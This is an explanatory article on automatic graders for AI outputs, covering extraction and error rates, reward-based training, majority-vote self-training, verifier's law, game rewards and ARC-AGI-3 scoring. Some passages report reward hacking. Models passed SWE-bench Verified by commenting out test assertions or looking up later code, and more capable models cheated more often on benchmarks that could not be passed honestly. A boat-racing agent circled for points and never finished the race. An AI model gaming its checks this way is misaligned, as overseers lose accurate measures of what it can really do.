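# Automatic graders: how machines decide whether an AI system's output is correct

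## What an automatic grader takes in, gives out and gets wrong

An automatic grader is a program or model that scores an AI system's output without a person reading it. Developers use graders where human markers would be too slow or too expensive, for example to mark a language model's answers to several thousand exam questions or to score a model's attempts during training. Graders range from three lines of code that compare two strings to large language models that follow a marking scheme.

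The official definition is close to the everyday one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". Under this definition, people still write the questions, the stored answers and the marking rules, but nobody looks at each answer.

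A grader is, formally, a function. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, write it as V(x, y, y\*), where x is the task, y is the output and y\* is a fixed reference for checking the output, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Some graders have no y\* and use only the task and the output. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to scoring tools that the company is now retiring, describes the same form. The developer writes a function that takes the model's output and the stored data for the task and returns a number. Other graders return a pass or fail, or a preference between two outputs.

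### From an answer to a score

Suppose a timetable question asks "How long is the journey?" and the reference answer is "3 hours". A model replies, "The train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:40, so the journey takes 180 minutes." The reply is correct, but whether a grader marks it correct depends on four stages that most graders have in some form.

**Extraction.** The grader has to find the answer in the reply. A common shortcut takes the last number, which here gives 180. If the model had added "with 1 change", the shortcut would have given 1. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends asking the model to put its final answer in a fixed slot, and having the extractor return nothing if the slot is missing or malformed. The advice came from a case in which Qwen3, an open model, reached its limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) while still reasoning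 about school maths problems. A fallback rule then took an intermediate number from the unfinished working, which made the model look broken. With a higher limit, the reasoning mode off and strict extraction, it scored 90.5%.

**Normalisation.** Next, the grader puts the extracted answer and the reference into a common form. It may strip spaces and full stops or turn number words into digits, and in the journey example it must also convert units. *STaD* (2026) gives this job to a language model, using a grading prompt under which 2000 g counts as equal to 2 kg. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) gives its grading model a unit-conversion tool.

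Missing units are harder to grade. Suppose the whole reply had been "3". The prompt in *CoSineVerifier* counts a numerically correct answer without units as correct. A rule in *AutoVerifier* (2026) accepts a bare number only when the question specifies the unit, and otherwise abstains. "How long is the journey?" doesn't specify a unit, so "3" passes under the first grader and gets no verdict from the second. Both behaviours reflect deliberate but different decisions about what counts as an answer, and evaluators seldom report which decision they made when they publish scores.

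**Comparison or judgement.** If the correct answer is "3 hours", a grader that compares raw strings rejects "180 minutes", but one that first converts both to minutes accepts it. For measured quantities, someone also has to choose a tolerance. The prompt in *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), for example, treats 96.56 km/h as a match for 60 mph if the two are approximately equal. If the output is a program, the grader runs it at this stage, and if it is an essay, a model reads and judges it.

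**Scoring.** The grader then turns the verdict into a number. For the journey this is 1 or 0, but many tasks have several parts. One example in OpenAI's guide grades a record with a name and an email address. A slightly misspelled name gets partial credit, the email must match exactly, and the score is the average of the two, so a record with the wrong email can't score above 0.5. The designer also needs a rule for when there is no verdict. In OpenAI's tool, if the grading code crashes, the output gets 0, the same score as a wrong answer.

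Some graders skip some of the four stages. A reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of outputs, can turn the full text into a numerical score in one step.

### The intended standard and the check

The person who wrote the journey question presumably wanted to know whether a model can work out a duration from a timetable. What the designer wants the score to measure is called the intended standard. The grader checks only whether a string taken from the reply converts to the same number of minutes as a stored string, so a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out will pass.

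Gupta and Joshi point out that passing a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a grading error only if the designer cares about valid reasoning as well as the final answer. An error rate therefore means little until somebody has written down what the grader was supposed to detect.

With agents, which act over many steps using software tools, the gap can be wide. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends by telling the user the flight is booked. What matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation, and a grader that searches the final message for the word "booked" doesn't check that. The gap can also count against the system being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ2-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic thinks the user got a better result than the expected solution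 would have given. I would call that a grading error only if the task was meant to measure service to the customer. An airline testing whether its policy holds might reasonably count the same result as a failure.

The International Network's guide uses the term construct validity for whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure. It also warns that deciding to automate makes evaluators more likely to measure whatever a machine can easily score. This problem can arise even if the grader makes no mistakes.

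### Wrong in two directions

A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and the grader's verdicts fall out like this:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 48 | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |
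| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Four figures follow from the table:

- The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs rejected: 12 / 60 = 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted: 2 / 40 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct: 48 / 50 = 96%.
- Recall is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts: 48 / 60 = 80%.

A benchmark using this grader would report 50% for a model that is right 60% of the time. If a weaker model answers only 100 of 1,000 questions correctly, the same grader accepts 80 of the 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 96% to 64% (80 / 125), and the reported score is 12.5% against a true 10%. So a grader with unchanged error rates understates the strong model's accuracy and overstates the weak one's. Precision depends on both the grader and the outputs it grades, so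 a figure measured on one set of outputs does not carry over to another. Evaluators who know both error rates can correct the reported score statistically.

Graders differ in which kind of error they make more often. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language model doing the same job with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

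Filling in such a table requires knowing, independently of the grader, which outputs were correct, so people usually mark a sample by hand. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this for maths by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value and counting every rejection as a false negative. Four configurations of common maths verifiers (graders that check an output against something fixed) accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. One of the four returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. Model outputs do not contain such rewrites in the same proportions, so the percentages are not error rates on any benchmark.

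### Four places where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi trace grading errors to four sources: the reference, the extraction, the checker, and any access that lets the graded system alter the check.

If the stored answer to the journey question were incorrectly "2 hours", a flawless comparison would fail every correct reply. Such errors survive even in carefully vetted material. FrontierMath, published by the research group Epoch AI, is a benchmark of several hundred research-level problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. An update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across the whole benchmark.

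Extraction errors can distort a whole ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models, used to require maths answers to end with one exact sentence, and it failed models that phrased the ending differently. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company regraded all 3,751 submitted models with a new grader, Math-Verify, which was better at extraction and at the later stages. The average score rose by 4.66 points, and the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. But Math-Verify also makes mistakes. Xin also tested it, and in its default configuration whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. For example, it could accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

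The checker can be too strict or too loose. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research results, Anthropic found that the grader penalised "96.12" when the expected value was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes, but these also addressed ambiguous tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, so the strict comparison explains only part of the rise. Xin found the opposite fault in a verifier that tolerated a relative difference of one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, though it rejected all such answers for smaller references.

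A graded system can also cause errors itself by exploiting what it has access to. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. In at least 0.2% of logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, models had passed by commenting out assertions, the lines that make a test fail. In another 0.1%, they had looked up later versions of the code, which contain the solution. These shares are small but may grow. In an experiment described in NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, researchers made common benchmarks impossible to pass honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

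### One score, two uses

Evaluators average a grader's scores over a fixed set of tasks and publish the result as a benchmark figure. Developers also use the scores to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each task. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as matching an answer or running tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

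Suppose the policy answers the journey question eight times and the grader accepts two of the replies. Those two get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.25. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. The two accepted replies get positive values and become more likely, while the other six get negative values and become less likely. If "180 minutes" is among those six, training has made a correct answer less likely. If all eight replies had received the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from them.

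A false positive rewards an incorrect output, and a policy may learn to produce whatever triggers it. Obtaining a high score without meeting the intended standard is called reward hacking. It is especially hard to notice when the same grader supplies both the reward and the published result, because an output that the grader wrongly accepts in training will be wrongly accepted again in the evaluation. Xin notes that using one grader for both is common for maths verifiers.

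### Kinds of grader

Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare an output with. The same question sorts the wider range of graders:

| Kind of grader | What it compares the output with | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Game, simulator or measurement | The rules of a game, or a measured quantity such as running time | Number |
| Reference comparison | A stored answer | Pass or fail |
| Unit tests and end-state checks | Expected behaviour of a program, or the expected state of a system afterwards | Pass or fail |
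| Proof checker | A formal statement and the rules of a logic | Pass or fail |
| Model judge | Instructions in a prompt, sometimes with a reference answer or a rival output | Verdict, number or preference |
| Rubric grader | A written list of criteria | Points |
| Reward model | Patterns learned from human comparisons or labels | Number |

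## Why training and measurement need a score first

With GRPO and other training methods that use rewards, a model learns nothing from replies that all get the same reward. Automated search and benchmarking have similar limits.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that should raise the expected reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, write the step as θ ← θ + η∇J, where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and J for the expected reward. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction with this formula:

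∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers task x with output y, r(y) is the reward for that output, and E is an average over the outputs the policy produces. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the parameter change that makes y more likely, and the reward for each output scales this change.

If every output gets the same reward c, whether 0 or 1, the expected update is zero. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the effects cancel: E[ c ∇ log π ] = c Σ ∇π = c ∇(1) = 0.

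If a policy has only two possible outputs, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and its one parameter is the log-odds of A, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)(r(A) − r(B)). The learning step is proportional to the difference between the two rewards. It also shrinks when p is close to 0, so a policy that almost never produces the good output learns very slowly, even from a perfect grader.

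In practice, training samples only a handful of outputs per task, and these often all get the same reward. Gupta and Joshi note that this is common even when the verifier is correct, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. Verma devotes a chapter to tasks where every reward starts at 0 and recommends partial credit, so that failed outputs can get different rewards. Without those differences, a model can still change on such a task, for example because training on easier tasks carries over.

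Search over candidate programs has the same requirement. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, a language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model builds on the better ones in the next round. If all candidates score the same, the system can only choose among them at random. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check, and one of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. The size of the outer hexagon works well as a score because even two poor packings usually differ in size. A grader that only checked whether a packing beat the record would give nearly every early attempt a 0.

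The requirement is slightly weaker for benchmarks, which need a score to measure models but need the scores to differ only when ranking them. A test on which every model scores 0% can't rank the models, but it suggests that none of them can do the tasks (or that the grader is broken).

### Learning from text that nobody has marked

Pretraining also uses a score, although nobody marks the model's predictions. Language models acquire much of their ability in this stage, by predicting the next token in huge bodies of text. The score for each prediction is its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers the average. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

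Unlabelled text can serve as its own answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such method, which turns ordinary prose into reinforcement learning tasks by rewarding a model for each correct next-token prediction.

Developers also use log-loss to make a model imitate selected examples, such as experts' solutions. Each training step follows ∇ log π(y | x) for the supplied text y. This is the policy-gradient formula with a reward of 1, except that the text comes from outside the policy. Log-loss needs no judgement of correctness, so it trains the model on false sentences as strongly as on true ones. Any such judgement happens earlier, when the examples are selected. In rejection sampling, for example, a model writes many answers, a grader discards the low-scoring ones, and the model then imitates the rest.

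### Learning from the model's own votes

Training in which the model supplies its own reward is a harder case for the argument. Zuo and colleagues had a model write 64 replies to each question, extracted the final answers and treated the most frequent one as correct. Replies that matched it got a reward of 1 and the others got 0. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the questions of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, without showing it the correct answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

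At the start of the run, the majority answer (the most frequent one) was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 42, and ten replies give 17 twice, 42 once and seven other numbers once each. The majority answer is 17, so the two replies of 17 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the reply of 42 wrongly gets 0. The other seven replies are wrong and rightly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are correct. In the real run, the majority answer made up only 16.6% of replies, so most wrong replies differed from it and rightly got 0.

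The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds. In the example, GRPO's formula gives each reply of 17 a weight of +2 and every other reply −0.5, so the only answer it reinforces is wrong. The 37% is a better guide to where training is heading, and the final accuracy of 40.2% is close to it, though that may be partly coincidence. On AMC, an easier competition, Zuo and colleagues found that a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. They attribute this to the votes becoming more accurate as the model improves.

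He and colleagues attribute both the gains and the later failures to what they call sharpening. In idealised majority-vote training, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, a 30% share rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%, and approaches 100% whether or not the answer is right. When they trained a small model on each of 25 problems separately, using its confidence as the reward, only 3 problems switched between right and wrong. On the other 22, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely.

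Sharpening over a large training set eventually fails. He et al. used majority votes as the reward on about 17,000 maths problems, and at first the results matched training with the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. Other self-generated rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetitive text.

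In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. This fits the success on AIME, which has few questions. Scores on other benchmarks rose even when nearly all of the majority answers to the 32 problems were wrong. Some of these gains probably have little to do with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind Zuo and colleagues' best-known result, by 21.4 points. One disputed explanation is that the model had memorised benchmark questions.

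Taking more votes fixes only one of the two errors that *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes. It helps when the sample misses the model's most common answer, but not when that answer is itself wrong.

A little outside checking helps much more. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that submits the majority answer to a proof checker. In one comparison, it averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for training with the true answers. In another study, getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random. Even a tool-based check with a precision of only 25 to 39% beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when it adjusted the weight of votes, though it did harm when it threw votes out.

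Reward-based training can change how a model performs a task only if some of the model's outputs score higher than others, but nobody has to judge correctness first. A vote among the model's own answers can supply the score for a while. However, the vote adds no new information about the right answers, and when the model's most common answers are wrong, it takes a check from outside the model to reveal the error.

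### Producing an answer and checking one

Outside checking is most useful when it takes less work than doing the task. A person solving a sudoku may have to try many combinations of digits, but someone checking a finished grid only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. By contrast, a dietary theory such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test.

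Preparation can make checking easier. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem at once, and that a good set of tests makes a program similarly quick to check. Somebody has to produce the key or the tests first, but can then reuse them for every later attempt.

Whether a particular model can profit from the difference is an empirical question. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it with the generation-verification gap. They take a generator f and a verifier g, use g's scores to filter or reweight f's outputs, and subtract the original accuracy from the new one:

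gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here J is average accuracy. With simple filtering, the gap for one question is precision minus the original accuracy. If the 100 outputs in the earlier table had all been attempts at one question, filtering would have raised accuracy from 60% to 96%, a gap of 36 points.

Song and colleagues had models generate 128 answers per question and then grade those answers. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model got 8.8% right, and self-checking added 17 percentage points. The Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, although checking a sudoku is far easier than solving one. Many of the smaller models did gain from checking school maths problems. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained plenty of maths checking and little sudoku checking. On trivia questions, the gain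 from self-checking stayed below one point at every model size, presumably because a model can't recognise a fact it hasn't learned.

These models date from 2024, so the size at which self-checking begins to work has probably changed. Two other findings may still hold for newer models. The gap shrank as the generator grew stronger, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. When models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers to school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Their answers also became less varied, and they became less likely to get at least one right when given many attempts at a question.

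He and colleagues obtained a steadier result on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used the model's own marking of its expressions as the reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit the marking, which became less accurate but then recovered. The model's true performance rose throughout.

### Verifier's law

In 2025 Wei turned the asymmetry into a prediction, which he calls verifier's law. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

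1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The score ranks solutions by degree, and doesn't merely pass or fail them.

The reasoning is based on the gradient formula. Fast, parallel checks allow more training steps, and accurate, graded scores make each step more informative. The fifth condition matters least in practice because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a continuous number.

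"Law" is a strong word for this claim. Wei gives no scale for how verifiable a task is, and whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can reply that the task wasn't solvable. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he also says it is hard for benchmarks that fail those conditions to become popular. If researchers mostly measure tasks that are easy to check, they will mostly see progress on those tasks, even if AI is improving just as fast on others.

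### Mathematics, code and rival explanations

Recent progress fits the pattern. He and colleagues credit the expansion of RLVR for the performance of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 in mathematics, coding and science. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on 8 September 2026. Human experts need far longer than a few seconds to check a research proof, unless it is written in a form that a proof checker can read. The result may therefore also show that skills learned on quickly checked problems carry over to harder ones.

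One rival explanation is that models have more data to learn from in mathematics and programming, where the public record is enormous and full of worked solutions. Some of the experiments above support it. Song and colleagues' sudoku result shows that easy checking isn't enough for a model without the right background. On the trivia questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 41%, although self-checking added almost nothing at either size. He and colleagues gave several models the same majority-vote reward and got very different outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning examples kept its reward accuracy above 80%.

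Money is another factor. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the "extraordinary resources" that the AI industry has put into mechanising theorem-proving, in the belief that it leads to more general reasoning. Commercial demand explains the effort on code well, but few customers pay for theorems. Investment is also hard to separate from verifiability, because companies have reason to spend where they can see results. No experiment has varied checking, data and money independently across whole fields. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that easy checking lets developers get more out of the data and money they already have.

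Only parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, are easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. They had AI agents devise training methods and data to improve the scores without much loss of general ability. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark withheld from the agents and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers did worse, but the researchers had at most eight hours and one attempt, so the agents' advantage may partly come from being able to try repeatedly and see their scores.

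Much alignment work has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the field includes vague, hard-to-supervise tasks whose results can look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Success on ten measured failures doesn't show that agents can avoid such errors on those tasks.

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, also posted on his blog. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the signatories see famous problems as landmarks because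 whoever solved one had usually found a new method. Their objection is about construct validity. A solved problem used to be good evidence of new understanding because people rarely solved one without it, but a system trained to produce solutions may do so.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) adds that the difference matters in practice because people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered. Others think the declaration defends too narrow an idea of mathematics. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), replies that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians can interpret an AI's proof together, as they already do with very long human ones. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics*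 (2026), wants public mathematical knowledge and understanding to grow, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but they don't agree on what counts as understanding it, so understanding fails the first of Wei's conditions, and a company that wanted to train for it would have to choose another proxy.

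## Scores from games, simulators and measurements

Board games avoid that dispute because the players agree before they start on what counts as a win. A program that knows the rules can determine the result from the final position. Similar graders read points from a video game, distance from a physics simulator or seconds from a clock. They seldom misread the number, so most of their problems arise when the number doesn't match the intended standard.

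### Learning from the final result

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself (Silver et al., 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*). It started with the rules but no human games. Its only score was the result of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

To learn about single moves from one number per game, AlphaZero uses a neural network with two outputs for each position: a probability for every legal move (p) and a prediction of the final result (v). Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and records what share of them began with each move (π). These shares are usually a better guide than p. After the game, training changes the network to reduce this quantity, plus a small penalty on large parameters:

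(z − v)² − π · log p

The first term moves the prediction for every position towards the actual result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so the next prediction for similar positions will be lower. The second term moves p towards the move probabilities produced by the search.

If a player makes 40 good moves and then loses through one blunder, scoring by the final result marks all 40 positions as losing. These errors average out over many games, and AlphaZero played 44 million in its chess training. It then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time.

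Self-play also solves the problem of equal scores. A beginner that played only Stockfish would get −1 every time. When it plays itself, it wins as often as it loses, and its opponent improves at the same rate it does.

### Comparing points across Atari games

Video games usually give points during play. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues released in 2013, runs games for the Atari 2600 console and reads the score from the console's simulated memory. The reward at each step is the change in the score.

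Games score points on very different scales. A rally in Pong is worth one point, while random button-pressing in Video Pinball earns about 16,000. Since the size of a learning step grows with the reward, a step-size setting that works for Pong would be far too large for Video Pinball. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) therefore clipped the rewards for its agent, DQN, so that every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1.

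Clipping rewards let DeepMind use the same settings for 49 games, but it also changed what the agent was learning to do. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1. DeepMind later showed an agent trained on clipped rewards that ate pellets and never chased ghosts, while an agent trained on rescaled rewards chased them and scored higher.

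To report results, Mnih and colleagues went back to the raw points and normalised them against two reference scores, one from random play and one from a professional games tester:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score is its margin over random play as a percentage of the tester's margin, which is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. On this scale, random play always scores 0% and the tester 100%.

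| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

Video Pinball has the highest percentage mainly because the tester barely beat random play, so the denominator is tiny. DQN's raw score there was about two and a half times the tester's. The mean of the four percentages is almost 1,000%, even though DQN never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, so researchers often report the median.

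The percentages also depend on which human sets the baseline. The tester had practiced each game for about two hours. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed using human world records instead. With the Breakout record of 864 points as the baseline, DQN's score on that game falls from 1,327% to 46%.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

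In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a skull to reach a key, which brings the first points. Random play almost never gets that far. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every attempt gets the same score. A common remedy, called shaping, is to add rewards for progress.

Careless shaping can make things worse. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer without penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start.

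Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. An agent that moves to a promising state gains a bonus, and it pays the bonus back when it leaves.

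Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to state B. From B it can either finish, for a reward of 1, or go back to A. With γ = 0.9, the designer could encourage progress in two ways. One is a flat bonus of 0.5 for every move from A to B. The other sets Φ(B) = 0.5 and gives A and the finish a potential of 0, so moving from A to B earns 0.45 and leaving B costs 0.5. For an agent standing in B, the total discounted rewards are:

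| Reward | Finish now | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| Flat bonus | 1 | 2.37 |
| Potential-based bonus | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the flat bonus, the best policy never finishes. The potential-based bonus lowers both totals by 0.5, so finishing still scores higher by the same margin. In general, the bonuses cancel along any path because each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step, after discounting, subtracts it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does.

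Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. But the theorem covers only which policy is best, and a badly chosen potential can still slow learning. The ideal potential is the best total reward obtainable from each state, here 0.9 for A and 1 for B, though a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. With this potential, every correct move scores 0 and going back immediately scores −0.19, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead.

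### The boat race

Game designers also shape rewards for human players. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on this score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

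The targets worked like the flat bonus in the table, because the boat gained points on each lap and never lost them. The game counted every point correctly. Human players finish because they know what a race is, but nothing in the agent's reward encoded that.

### ARC-AGI-3: levels and actions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, scores both whether a player succeeds and how efficiently. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal themselves. The designers deliberately made rewards sparse. Apart from the easy opening levels, they wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, according to the design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

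For each completed level, the grader divides the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Exploratory moves count as actions, but reasoning doesn't, however long it takes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic penalty on exploration, though the human baseline also includes people's exploratory moves.

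Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose the AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never completes level 5. Its score for the game is

(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 32%

although it completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize first used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it switched to the median player because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. The median covers only people who completed the level, so the baseline is stricter than a median of all players would be. In one public game, only 2 of 12 players completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled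 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level can make up for weak play on another. (The design paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.) The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. ARC Prize describes a benchmark score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, but an AI that takes twice the baseline on level 1 of a five-level game and gets 115% on the other four still scores 100% for the game.

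### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Both setups used the same scoring formula, but they used different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

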